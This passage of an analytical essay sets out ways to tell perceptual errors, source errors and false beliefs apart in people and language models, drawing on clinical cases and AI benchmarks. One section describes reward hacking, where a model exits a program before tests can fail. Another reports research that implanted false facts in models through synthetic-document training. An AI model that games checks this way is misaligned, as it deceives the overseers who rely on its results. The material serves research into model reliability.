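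Some of the misreadings may not be perceptual errors either. Gemma 3 12B failed to repeat the supplied word on 63.2% of trials when it did everything in one reply, but on only 10.4% when the instructions came one at a time. Copying a short word is easy for a model of this size, so it may have read the word correctly but misapplied the instructions, supplying a new word where it should have repeated the old one. Asking it only to quote the pair would help distinguish misreading from misapplied instructions.

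The perfect scores on self-generated words are weak evidence about memory, because the incomplete pair and the model's own word were still in the text it was processing. The model could look up the answer, like a person who still had the page in view.

Perfect scores also make d′ hard to interpret. Ranjan and colleagues count "internal" as the signal, and after the usual adjustment for a perfect score, the hit rate has a z of about 2.75 for every model, so only false alarms can change d′. In the longer version, Gemma 3 12B misattributed to itself 46.5% of the words it had correctly repeated, yet its d′ is about 2.8, which would normally indicate excellent sensitivity. The same figures give a c of about −1.3, a strong bias towards "internal", but they can't show how much of the result is due to bias because the hit rate is at its limit.

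### Source errors after a delay

In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any source questions. In half of the runs, they received feedback on each response. The table shows the average accuracy across the six models, with 50% expected from guessing.

| Condition | All supplied words | Supplied words repeated correctly | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 79.1% | 38.5% |
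| Feedback | 56.5% | 53.4% | 56.7% |

After a delay, excluding misreadings no longer brought accuracy close to 100%. The models made many source errors about words they had read and repeated correctly, so misreading can't be the main explanation.

Ranjan and colleagues argue that the better results for supplied words support Johnson and Raye's framework, because perceived items have richer detail. A preference for answering "external" is a simpler explanation. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ near zero, so they could hardly tell the sources apart. In 376 of 400 runs, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed every one of its own words to the user. This looks like the externalizing bias in people, but people usually identify sources well above chance in such tasks.

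Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. Feedback raised the 10-pair d′ to 2.28, but it also made average confidence higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Confidence did not reliably indicate the source, as is also true of people who mistake imagery for perception.

Feedback lowered Gemma 3 12B's d′ to −0.95 in the shorter version. The model was systematically giving the wrong label, so it must have retained some information about the source. An unbiased observer with that d′ would be right about 32% of the time, and reversing every answer would raise that to about 68%. A tester who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the model had lost track of the sources, when it had apparently reversed the labels. Ranjan and colleagues could not determine why from the answers alone.

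The software may also have caused some of the errors. The experimenters left the context length, which limits how much of a conversation the model receives, at its default setting. If a long run exceeded the limit, the earliest word pairs would have dropped out, and the model would have had to guess. Llama 3.3's good results suggest that this didn't happen throughout, but it was more likely in the longer conversations with feedback. A tester could check by asking the model to quote the original exchange before naming the source. If the model quotes it correctly but still names the wrong source, missing text is not the cause.

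## Separating false beliefs from false perceptions

Someone who mistakes a mental image of a man in the hall for a real man may accept correction at once. But if they keep insisting that he was there, change the locks and warn the neighbours, they have a false belief as well as a false perception.

### The marks of a belief

A single false statement can't show that someone holds a false belief, because people also say false things when they guess, joke or misread. Suppose Omar wrongly thinks that the bridge near his house is closed. We can expect him to say so whether someone asks "Is the bridge closed?" or "Can I drive across the river here?" We can also expect him to take the longer road to work and leave home earlier, even if nobody has mentioned the bridge. If he then sees a bus cross it, his answers, route and departure time should all change together.

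How an error responds to evidence is harder to interpret. Omar gives up his belief when a bus passes, but a delusion by definition persists despite contrary evidence, so whether an error survives such evidence does not reliably show whether it is a belief. The kind of change that removes the error is more informative. A false perception should depend on the conditions of looking or listening, while a false belief should depend on what the person learns.

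*Episodic Visual Hallucinations, Inference and Free Energy* (Collerton, Tsuda and Nara, 2024) cites a survey of people who manage their own visual hallucinations, in which turning on a light or looking away could restore normal vision. Learning about eye disease probably wouldn't make a hallucinated figure in a hall disappear, though it might stop the person from believing that someone was there. This difference is an imperfect test for separating false perceptions from false beliefs, because turning on a light also provides evidence that the hall is empty.

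### Seeing without believing, and the reverse

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal. Measuring them corrects the belief that one is longer but doesn't change how they look. Someone who has measured them would bet that they are equal, and if asked to cut two strips of paper to match them, would cut both to the same length. That person could still honestly answer yes to "Is the top line longer?" if they took the question to be about how the lines look.

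People with Charles Bonnet syndrome are in a similar position, except that the figures they see aren't there at all. Waters and colleagues report that these people generally attach no personal meaning to the figures, whereas many people with psychosis fear that something bad will happen unless they act on what they see. The visions are broadly similar in form, which suggests that vividness alone doesn't produce conviction. But few studies compare the two groups directly, and people who know their eyes are failing can readily explain strange sights.

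Anton's syndrome is closer to a false belief than to a false perception. After damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, some patients are blind but insist that they can see. They walk into furniture, describe a doctor's clothes wrongly, and blame poor light or missing glasses. They maintain the belief when questions are reworded, act on it, and keep it despite evidence that would convince almost anyone else.

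It is less clear what these patients experience. In 1995, Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described a patient who could still form visual images and apparently mistook them for sight, for example when touching an object. That patient's false belief came from an error about the source of the images. Another patient might have no visual experience and produce a plausible description anyway. Both would say that they can see, so an examiner has to ask separately how things look, what is really there and what the patient would do about it.

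### An impostor with the right face

In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* traces the most influential explanation to a model with two routes for recognising faces, one conscious and one emotional. Some people with face blindness can't tell whose face they are looking at, yet their skin conducts electricity better when the face is familiar, a sign of an emotional response. According to *Levels and kinds of explanation*, Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that Capgras patients recognise the face but lack the emotional response, and later skin conductance measurements supported this.

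A man with Capgras delusion sees that his wife's face is right in every detail but doesn't feel that he knows her, and he believes she is an impostor. A brain injury could also explain the missing feeling, so the feeling alone doesn't explain why he believes this. Two-factor theories therefore add a second fault, in the ability to evaluate and reject unlikely ideas.

Bayes' rule shows why an odd experience shouldn't be enough:

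new odds = starting odds × how much likelier the experience is with an impostor

Suppose the man starts with odds of one to a million that someone has replaced his wife, and the missing feeling is 1,000 times more likely if the woman is an impostor than if she is his wife. The odds that she is an impostor are then still only one to 1,000, so he should look for another explanation.

*The Generative Adversarial Brain* recounts that some patients have such abnormal experiences but no delusion, which is good evidence that a delusion also requires something else to go wrong. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* cites a study of stroke patients with Capgras and similar delusions. Their lesions were functionally connected to an area that is active when things feel familiar, and to right frontal areas that are active when something violates expectations. This fits the theory, though detecting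 a violated expectation is only one part of evaluating a belief.

The psychologist Ryan McKay has questioned what the second fault is. If patients can't absorb evidence against the delusion, it is odd that they could absorb the abnormal experience that started it. McKay suggests that patients give too much weight to how well an idea explains the experience, and too little to how unlikely the idea was beforehand.

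In the example, ignoring the starting odds makes an impostor seem 1,000 times as likely as the real wife. This explains why the delusion forms, but it explains less well why it lasts. If the wife answers private questions that an impostor would get right only one time in a million, the odds should shift to 1,000 to one against an impostor. To keep the delusion, the man would need a further belief, such as that the impostor had been well briefed.

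Hallucinations can also be the abnormal experience that leads to a delusion. *A cognitive account of belief* describes a model of persecutory delusions in which people try to explain voices or actions that feel involuntary. Anxiety and a habit of deciding on little evidence can lead them to accept a threatening explanation. They may still hold the false belief after the voices stop.

### One process for hallucinations and delusions

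A rival account, predictive processing, attributes hallucinations and delusions to the same process. It holds that what a person perceives is an estimate that combines expectations with evidence from the senses, each weighted by how reliable it seems:

estimate = (weight of expectation × expected value + weight of senses × sensed value) / sum of the weights

Suppose a listener expects a voice with a loudness of 6, but the room is silent, so the sensed loudness is 0. If the senses get nine times the weight of the expectation, the estimated loudness is 0.6, which is easy to ignore. If the expectation gets three times the weight of the senses, the estimate is 4.5, and the listener may hear a voice.

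*Are clinical delusions adaptive?* explains that theories of this kind do not sharply separate perception from belief. Perceptions are estimates about what is happening here and now, while beliefs are more abstract estimates about longer stretches of time, and each constantly adjusts the other. If expectations carry too much weight, a person could see things that aren't there and also keep believing ideas that the evidence contradicts.

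Supporters of this account cite conditioned hallucinations, in which people who hear voices are more likely to report a tone they have learned to expect. They also cite pareidolia, which is seeing faces or objects in meaningless patterns. *No common factor for illusory percepts* notes that people with Lewy body dementia, many of whom hallucinate, experience pareidolia more than healthy people do. The paper found that pareidolia was associated with a tendency towards delusions, but it did not find the common factor one might expect if a single weighting controlled all kinds of illusory percept.

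Other evidence suggests that expectations are too weak. People normally predict the sensations that their own speech and movements cause, and these predictions dampen the sensations. If the prediction fails, inner speech may seem to come from someone else. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* reports that patients with more severe hallucinations dampen predictable touch signals less. However, *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* notes that the evidence from speech is inconsistent.

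Collerton and colleagues raise a different problem. In one case report, a patient saw a boy where there were cushions on a settee, and removing the cushions reduced the hallucination. Missing sensory evidence doesn't easily explain this, because the hallucination depended on the evidence the cushions provided. It is also unclear why anyone would strongly expect to see a boy there the first time. Such reports describe single cases, and some may be illusions rather than hallucinations, but they show that the surroundings matter as well as the brain.

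*Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* argues that the single-process account and two-factor theories conflict less than they seem to, because they work at different levels of explanation. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* also argues that the two can be combined. This seems right, but it makes the single-process account much less distinctive. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, expectations would have to override sensory input in vision while leaving belief intact. If the process can fail at one level and not another, clinicians still have to test perception and belief separately.

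### Whether beliefs change how things look

Predictive accounts assume that beliefs can alter perception. In a 2016 review, the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that no experiment had convincingly shown this. They said many studies had instead measured participants' judgements, memory or wish to please the experimenter.

One of their examples was a report that hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack. When other researchers told participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity, the effect disappeared. The original participants had probably guessed the purpose of the experiment and adjusted their estimates.

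Firestone and Scholl also used a test that should cancel out any real change in appearance. In an earlier study, people holding a wide rod judged the gap between two poles to be narrower, as if the difficulty of passing through had changed how it looked. Firestone and Scholl had people holding the rod adjust a second gap to match the first. If the rod made gaps look narrower, both should have looked narrower, and the match should have been accurate. People still set the second gap too narrow, so the effect must have come from something other than appearance.

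Critics replied that other effects pass such tests. Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward hid pictures from awareness by showing flashing patterns to one eye. Hearing the right word beforehand, such as "pumpkin", increased people's sensitivity to the hidden picture as well as their readiness to say yes. Firestone and Scholl would attribute results like this to attention, which everyone agrees can change what people see, much as turning the head does. Lupyan considers attention one way that knowledge affects perception, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of knowledge on perception.

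If Firestone and Scholl are right, correcting a belief should never change how something looks, whereas their critics hold that a false belief can cause a false perception, so correcting the belief may remove both. An experimenter can test this in a particular case by changing what people believe while keeping the stimulus the same, then measuring belief and appearance separately. Measuring the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler corrects the belief that their lengths differ, but the lines still look unequal. Predictive theorists usually answer that the expectations in early vision are too strong, or too isolated, for that knowledge to affect them.

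### Misconceptions and guesses in language models

A language model can also output a falsehood because it has absorbed one or because it lacks the correct information. Many texts repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. A model that has absorbed the myth should repeat it across many wordings of the question, and should also overestimate how much brain tissue a person could lose without noticing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has no stored date to repeat, and the guess should have little effect on its other answers.

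Giving the same false answer consistently doesn't show that a model believes it. When asked for a date, a model may repeat the same guess because that date is slightly more probable than the others and its settings make it always choose the most probable option. Rephrasing the question exposes many such guesses, and searching the training text may reveal where a misconception came from, but neither shows that the model uses the claim for anything.

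*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's definition, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked directly. This definition is easy to test, but a memorised slogan would count as a belief. A stricter test would also need questions that don't mention the claim.

### Implanting a false fact

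Researchers can create a misconception on purpose and then test which features of belief it has. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they actually use about 350°F.

They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the fact in the prompt. The second directly edited the parameters that link a subject to a fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

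To see whether the model used the fact, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long hot ovens last. The model usually passed when it had been given the fact through prompting or document training, but mostly failed when it had been edited directly.

In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Under this pressure, the prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it. Longer reasoning also made little difference, at least in Qwen3-32B with up to 1,200 tokens.

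The claim's plausibility mattered a great deal. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied that law to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Whether this model had a false belief depends on which test one uses, and a tester who used only the physics problems would have missed the conflict.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to check whether the model represented the implanted claims as true. Standard probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the claims as true after either prompting or document training. Yet the prompted model abandoned its claims in debate, which is a good reason not to treat a probe's result as proof of belief.

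A stricter probe, trained in Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, detected all but the most plausible of the falsehoods. But it may have picked up something other than disbelief, such as words for surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web pages.

Training a model on new documents for every fact is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to treat whatever appeared in a labelled slot of its prompt as true. They then tested it on facts it had not trained on, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. On simple questions, the "belief rate" rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When a user pushed back, these beliefs were weaker than those produced by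 training on documents for each fact.

Sutradhar and Roger's belief rate counts a response only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source. This is a questionable measure of belief, because a person can believe something and remember reading it in a newspaper, and a model that cites the prompt has correctly identified where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not citing the prompt. This raised the score on some tests, but they acknowledge that it could have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without changing how much it believed the fact.

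They looked for hidden disbelief by decoding the model's internal activity into words and counting terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact, but rare when the newly trained one did. They also found that the older method, which trained models on documents about a single false fact, made them worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Implanting a falsehood may therefore change more broadly what a model accepts as real.

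### A belief that doesn't steer later learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that an implanted belief can pass tests like these and still not have the expected effect. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. Models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that such hacking is acceptable prevents the wider misbehaviour.

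Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same result by teaching a model a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debate. But after the model learned to hack on 103 coding problems, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

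One suggested explanation is that document training can add a new association but struggles to override an existing one, in this case between hacking and bad behaviour. In a control experiment, models trained on documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views did adopt those views after learning to hack. However, the main result doesn't prove that the first model lacked the belief. A person can sincerely believe that spiders are harmless and still flinch at one, because some learned reactions don't depend on belief. The implanted claim was also partly a value judgement, unlike a purely factual claim about an oven's temperature.

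### What models do with sentences about belief

Other tests measure whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. If a user says "I believe that" followed by a falsehood, a model should be able to acknowledge that the user believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced questions for this purpose, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the published results for 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

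Models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. The drop was only 1.6% when the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that". Since the models can evidently separate belief from truth in Mary's case, the larger drop is unlikely to come from a missing concept of belief. It looks more like a habit in how they answer, because they often corrected the user's facts instead of answering the question. None of the models tested is now among the strongest.

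Getting such questions right doesn't show that a model reasons about beliefs either. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, on a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but it is absurd to assert because asserting something implies that you believe it.

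The models mostly judged such sentences as people do, placing them between sensible sentences and outright contradictions. They also accepted them much more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But their judgements about what a speaker could mean didn't match what the models would say in the same situation. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a rule they had learned about the paradox. A model's use of the words "I believe" is therefore weak evidence that it has the belief.

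### Whether a model can have beliefs at all

Some critics say that language models can't have false beliefs because they only predict the next word and so have no beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans keep track of many truths because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might similarly keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text.

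A better objection is that a model can represent a claim without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every representation is a belief, even in minds that have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but someone who imagines a dragon has made no mistake. Similarly, a model that plays a flat-earther in a story may represent a flat Earth in detail, and it would be wrong to call that representation a false belief.

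Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, stay coherent when a sentence is reworded or combined with others, take the same form across topics, and influence the model's output. A representation can seem to meet three of these requirements and still fail the fourth. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes with over 80% accuracy on simple facts fell to 40–60% when the test included sentences with "not", so those probes had not found a general representation of truth.

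The accuracy requirement applies to the method of measurement, so it does not rule out false beliefs. Researchers first check the method on facts the model should know, then use it to look for errors. However, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but think current techniques may fail to measure them.

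Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer the most direct test of the functional view. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. If a model acts on a belief, a single number z, its degree of belief, should predict all 16 answers. For a yes/no decision, they used

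log-odds of answering yes = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, using one kind of answer to predict the other ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were less consistent. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the chance of winning is above a third. Weaker models often needed higher confidence to take a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently.

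Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the number is a belief. The number might be only a tally of risk factors in a patient's record. Even then, the functional term is useful, because a false tally that guides a diagnosis, a bet and a recommendation would need the same correction as a false belief.

It is less clear whether a false belief belongs to the model or only to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each round of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning came before. A model may therefore act on a false belief throughout one conversation but not in the next. A tester who suspects a misconception from training should repeat the questions in a new conversation.

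## Writing the criteria and classifying a set of errors

After running several of these tests on a false answer, a tester still has to classify the error. Testers should write the rules for this before they see the results, because afterwards they can make almost any pattern of answers fit the explanation they prefer. The table lists what to observe before using each label.

| Label | Observation in a person | Observation in a machine | What to rule out |
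|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | The person reports something about the present scene that a recording or measurement contradicts | The output misstates an image, recording or text that the model received | A wrong reference, a misunderstood question, an input that never arrived |
| Gap-filling error | The person gives a specific false answer as fact, where the needed memory is lost, out of reach or never existed | The model gives a specific false answer as fact, and the right one never appears or appears only after rewording or reasoning | A falsehood learned from other people or from training text, a guess that the question demanded |
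| Source error | The person names the wrong origin for content whose origin the tester knows | The model quotes the content correctly but attributes its own words to the user or a document, or the reverse | Forgotten or misread content, a preference for one source, text that has dropped out of the conversation |
| False belief | The person keeps to the claim in any wording and acts on it when nobody has mentioned it | The model repeats the claim across wordings and new conversations, and relies on it in tasks that don't mention it | A guess that happens to repeat, an appearance that the person doesn't trust, role play |
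| Response bias | Over trials with and without a signal, the person favours one answer, and rewards shift that preference without changing how the signal looks or sounds | Over a mixed set of questions, the model favours one answer even when the input gives no evidence for it | Poor sensitivity, a change in perception that affects every trial |

A perceptual error is a false claim about the present input, whatever its cause. Response bias and false belief are explanations for an error, so a perceptual error can also have one of these labels. For example, a model that reports a dog in a picture without one has made a perceptual error, and it may have done so because it tends to answer yes.

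One false "yes" can't establish response bias, so the tester needs a whole set of trials.

### The order of the tests

1. Fix the reference and confirm that the claim is false.
2. Remove or replace the input and see whether the answer changes.
3. Mix trials with and without the signal, to measure sensitivity and any preference for one answer.
4. Supply what the input shows in another form, such as a name, a caption or a list of values.
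5. Ask the question again in other wordings, then with room for reasoning.
6. Ask for the exact content, then ask where it came from.
7. Set tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, and only then present evidence against it.

This order keeps the tester from giving away answers too early. Once the tester has named the moth in a photograph, they can no longer test whether the model can identify it. A patient who has heard what the ward notes contain may change their account to match. With a model, the tester can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each step. This isn't possible with a patient, so the order matters much more in the clinic. The clinician should also ask for the patient's account in their own words before asking specific questions, because leading questions can produce false reports.

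Early results also affect how we should interpret later ones. For example, a recognition check made of yes/no questions reveals little if the model always answers yes.

Most errors don't need all seven steps. If the input never contained the answer, the tester can go straight from step 1 to step 5. If the available tests can't distinguish between the remaining explanations, the right label is "undecided".

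### Five errors

The details of these five cases are invented.

A speech recogniser transcribes ten seconds of room noise as "Thank you for watching". Two listeners hear no speech in the recording, so the correct transcript is empty and the words are a perceptual error. If the recogniser produces the same phrase for other recordings without speech, the phrase probably comes from the training data rather than from anything particular to this recording.

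To check for response bias, the tester mixes 100 clips that contain speech with 100 that don't. The recogniser writes words for 90 of the clips with speech and 60 of those without, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.03 and a bias (c) of −0.77. It can partly tell speech from noise but writes words on very little evidence. This test can't determine whether noise resembles speech inside the recogniser or the recogniser has a low threshold for writing words. A low threshold would be the more likely explanation if a built-in no-speech estimate, like Whisper's, separated the clips much better than the transcripts do.

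**A misread chart value.** A vision-language model is shown a bar chart of yearly sales and gives the 2021 figure as 60. The spreadsheet behind the chart has 40. Without the chart, the model gives no figure. When the tester redraws the 2021 bar at 20, the answer falls to 30, so the model is using the bar but misreading its height. It answers correctly when given the values as text, so it can interpret the question.

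This is a fairly clear perceptual error. If the answer had stayed at 60 after the redrawing, the model might have been reading the wrong bar, and asking it to list every value would have helped to check. Determining whether the vision encoder failed to encode the height or the language model failed to use it would require access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

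**An invented citation.** A user asks a language model for an article on bridge corrosion and gets an author, title, journal and year. The article is not in the journal's table of contents, which is better evidence that it doesn't exist than a failed web search. The user supplied no document, so the model can't have misread one.

The tester asks again in ten wordings, each in a new conversation. If the model names a different nonexistent article each time, this is a gap-filling error. If some answers name a real article by the same author, it is still a gap-filling error, specifically a failed retrieval. If the same nonexistent article appears every time, the model may have learned it from a text that cites it, or it may be repeating its most probable guess. Without access to the training text, the tester may be unable to tell which. If the model had introduced the article with "According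 to the file you sent", it would also have made a source error.

**A voice in an empty room.** A woman reports that a man spoke her name while she was alone in the kitchen. In most such cases nobody has a recording, and the clinician can't exclude a neighbour or a radio. Her report still counts on a clinical questionnaire, but under these criteria the error is undecided at step 1. Now suppose her phone was recording and picked up no voice. If she describes the voice as coming from behind her at normal speaking volume, rather than as a loud thought, she has probably had a hallucination, which is a perceptual error.

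Whether she also has a false belief depends on whether she then searched the house or went on cooking because she knew that nobody was there. Whether the voice was her own inner speech remains unknown. A word-pair test could show that she tends to attribute her own words to other people, but not that she did so in the kitchen.

**An amnesic patient's account of yesterday.** A man with Korsakoff's syndrome says he spent yesterday at his office, but the ward notes show he never left the hospital. His claim concerns the past, so it isn't a perceptual error. Clinicians would call it a confabulation, and it meets the criteria for a gap-filling error if he has no memory of yesterday and offers the account as fact.

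His family confirms that he worked in that office for 20 years, so he may be misdating a real memory. Before classifying anyone, the tester should define whether a wrong date counts as a wrong source. If he also asks for his briefcase and tries to leave for work, he is acting on the claim, which suggests a false belief. If he drops the subject and gives a different account an hour later, he probably has no stable belief about yesterday. The tester may not be able to tell whether he is misdating a particular day or piecing together a typical one, because nobody can check what happened on every working day in 20 years.

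### Labels assigned without testing the system

In many benchmarks, researchers assign a type or cause to an error by inspecting the question or the answer, without further testing the model that made it. This takes much less work, so they can label thousands of errors.

*MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides errors about images into 12 types spread over perception and reasoning, and tests whether models can mark the wrong words in 2,155 responses. GPT-4o, which is now old, scored highest among the general-purpose models, with an average F1 score of 41%. One example from the paper shows why marking is hard. A picture contains a black shirt and white pants, and a model reports "black pants". An annotator could mark "black", which would make this a colour error, or "pants", which would make it an object error.

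In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same 12 types to build a set of about 28,000 labelled responses. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the errors in wrong answers and inserted errors into right ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of the set and tested it on 733 held-out responses, where it found and classified errors with an F1 score of 59.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had supplied the labels, scored 53.1% when it had to find and classify the errors from scratch.

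*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models classify the error in a written chain of reasoning about an image. GPT-5 wrote each chain to contain one error of a chosen kind: visual perception, knowledge, question comprehension or reasoning. Twenty experts then reviewed 10,000 chains and discarded any whose error was incoherent, mislabelled or open to more than one label. After a further quality check, 1,997 remained. Gemini 3 Pro classified 66.7% of the errors correctly, compared with 76–90% for human experts and 23% for random choice.

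For text-only models, *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the questions in advance. Its 9,448 items cover 65 tasks, and each item is meant to test for one kind of failure: false stored knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning or failure to follow instructions. Of the 24 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average "hallucination rate", 13.9%, and Llama 3 8B had the highest, 32.0%. Neither is a current leading model. The rate covers far more than false statements. For example, one 66-item task forbids commas, so using a comma there counts towards the rate.

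The next table applies the published definitions to four errors.

| Error | Jin and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a mug to the left of a plate when the picture shows it on the right | Reasoning | Visual perception | Not covered |
| Misreading the value of one bar in a chart | Perception | Visual perception | Not covered |
| Giving the wrong year for a treaty | Reasoning | Knowledge | False or missing knowledge |
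| Misreporting a clause of a contract supplied as text | Not covered | Not covered | Reasoning |

The clearest disagreement is over the mug. Jin and colleagues class the error as reasoning because the model has to compare two objects, while Shi and colleagues class it as perception because the model has misinterpreted the picture. Both arguments are sensible, and the sentence about the mug isn't enough to decide between them, but a test might be. If the model still gives the wrong side after receiving the positions of both objects as text, its reasoning is at fault. If it then answers correctly, it probably had trouble getting the positions from the picture. If a perceptual error is defined as one about the present input, the errors about the mug and the contract clause both qualify, whatever the mechanism.

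GPT-5 wrote the errors in *MMErroR* on request, imitating misreadings rather than making them. A score of 66.7% therefore measures how well a model recognises the kind of mistake GPT-5 was imitating, and the model may be better or worse at diagnosing real ones. The same problem affects the inserted errors that make up almost half of Jin and colleagues' training examples.

The weak point of *PRISM* is that it gives each question a fixed label, even though whether knowledge is missing depends on the model. Wu and colleagues also define one kind of "knowledge error" as a false answer from a model that has the relevant knowledge. This groups failed retrieval with stored falsehoods, although the two need different remedies.

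Such labels can still be useful. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 200 of the faulty chains and asked it to answer the original questions. It got 82.5% right with the chain alone, 84.0% when they also told it which step was wrong, and 90.5% when they told it the type of error. But the types they gave it were correct by design, and a model that had to identify the type itself would often get it wrong.

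Jin and colleagues tried this with error types that their trained model had predicted. Over four rounds of feedback, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 76.8% when the feedback was only a general warning that its answer might be wrong. It reached 77.6% when the feedback marked the wrong words, 79.4% when it also named the error type, and 81.2% with a full explanation. Most of the gain came without any diagnosis, and adding the type corrected only about 13 more of the 733 answers.

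Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that their classes of error respond differently to training. Training Llama 3.1 8B on worked maths problems lowered its error rate on maths from 95% to 89%, but raised the rate for missing knowledge from 12% to 30%. The training also made the model much worse at following instructions, so the increase may not reflect a loss of knowledge.

### Errors with more than one cause

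A model may read a bar of 40 as 60, then add 30 and get 95. Supplying the right value changes the answer to 75, which is still wrong because the model also added incorrectly. Correcting one suspected cause at a time reveals both errors, but a scheme with one label per answer would hide one of them. The tester must decide in advance whether to count only the earliest error or every error.

The share of hallucinations with more than one cause is uncertain. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, inspected 200 hallucinations by hand. They attributed roughly 16% to perception, meaning that the model had captured too little visual evidence, and 20% to reasoning that had drifted from the evidence. Both occurred in about 10%.

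The 10% may be separate from the other two groups or included in both. If it is separate, 46% of the cases have an assigned cause and 54% have none. If it is included, the figures are 26% and 74%. Cases with both causes make up 22% of those with an assigned cause on the first reading and 38% on the second. Either way, most of the 200 cases fit neither explanation. Some may have involved missing knowledge or a preference for one answer, which a division into perception and reasoning does not cover.

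Lu and colleagues also found a sign that the two causes interact. In the model R1-Onevision, strengthening the attention heads associated with reasoning lowered accuracy on a maths test by 3.9 points. Strengthening the heads associated with perception as well raised accuracy to 5.6 points above the original level. This was an exception among their 15 combinations of model and test, so it shows only that such an interaction can happen.

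Benchmark designers handle mixed causes in opposite ways. Shi and colleagues allow only one error per chain to keep the labels clear, but acknowledge that in real failures one error often leads to others. *ZINA* (Wada, 2026) describes 20,000 artificial examples built to reflect how one type of error depends on another, along with 6,900 real outputs labelled by hand. Testing on single errors is better for checking whether a classifier works at all, but it doesn't measure how the classifier would perform on ordinary output.

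### Whether two raters agree

Two people should classify the same errors separately, for example by each sorting 100 errors into "perceptual" and "other". They should agree more often than they would by chance.

| | Rater B: perceptual | Rater B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: perceptual | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater A: other | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

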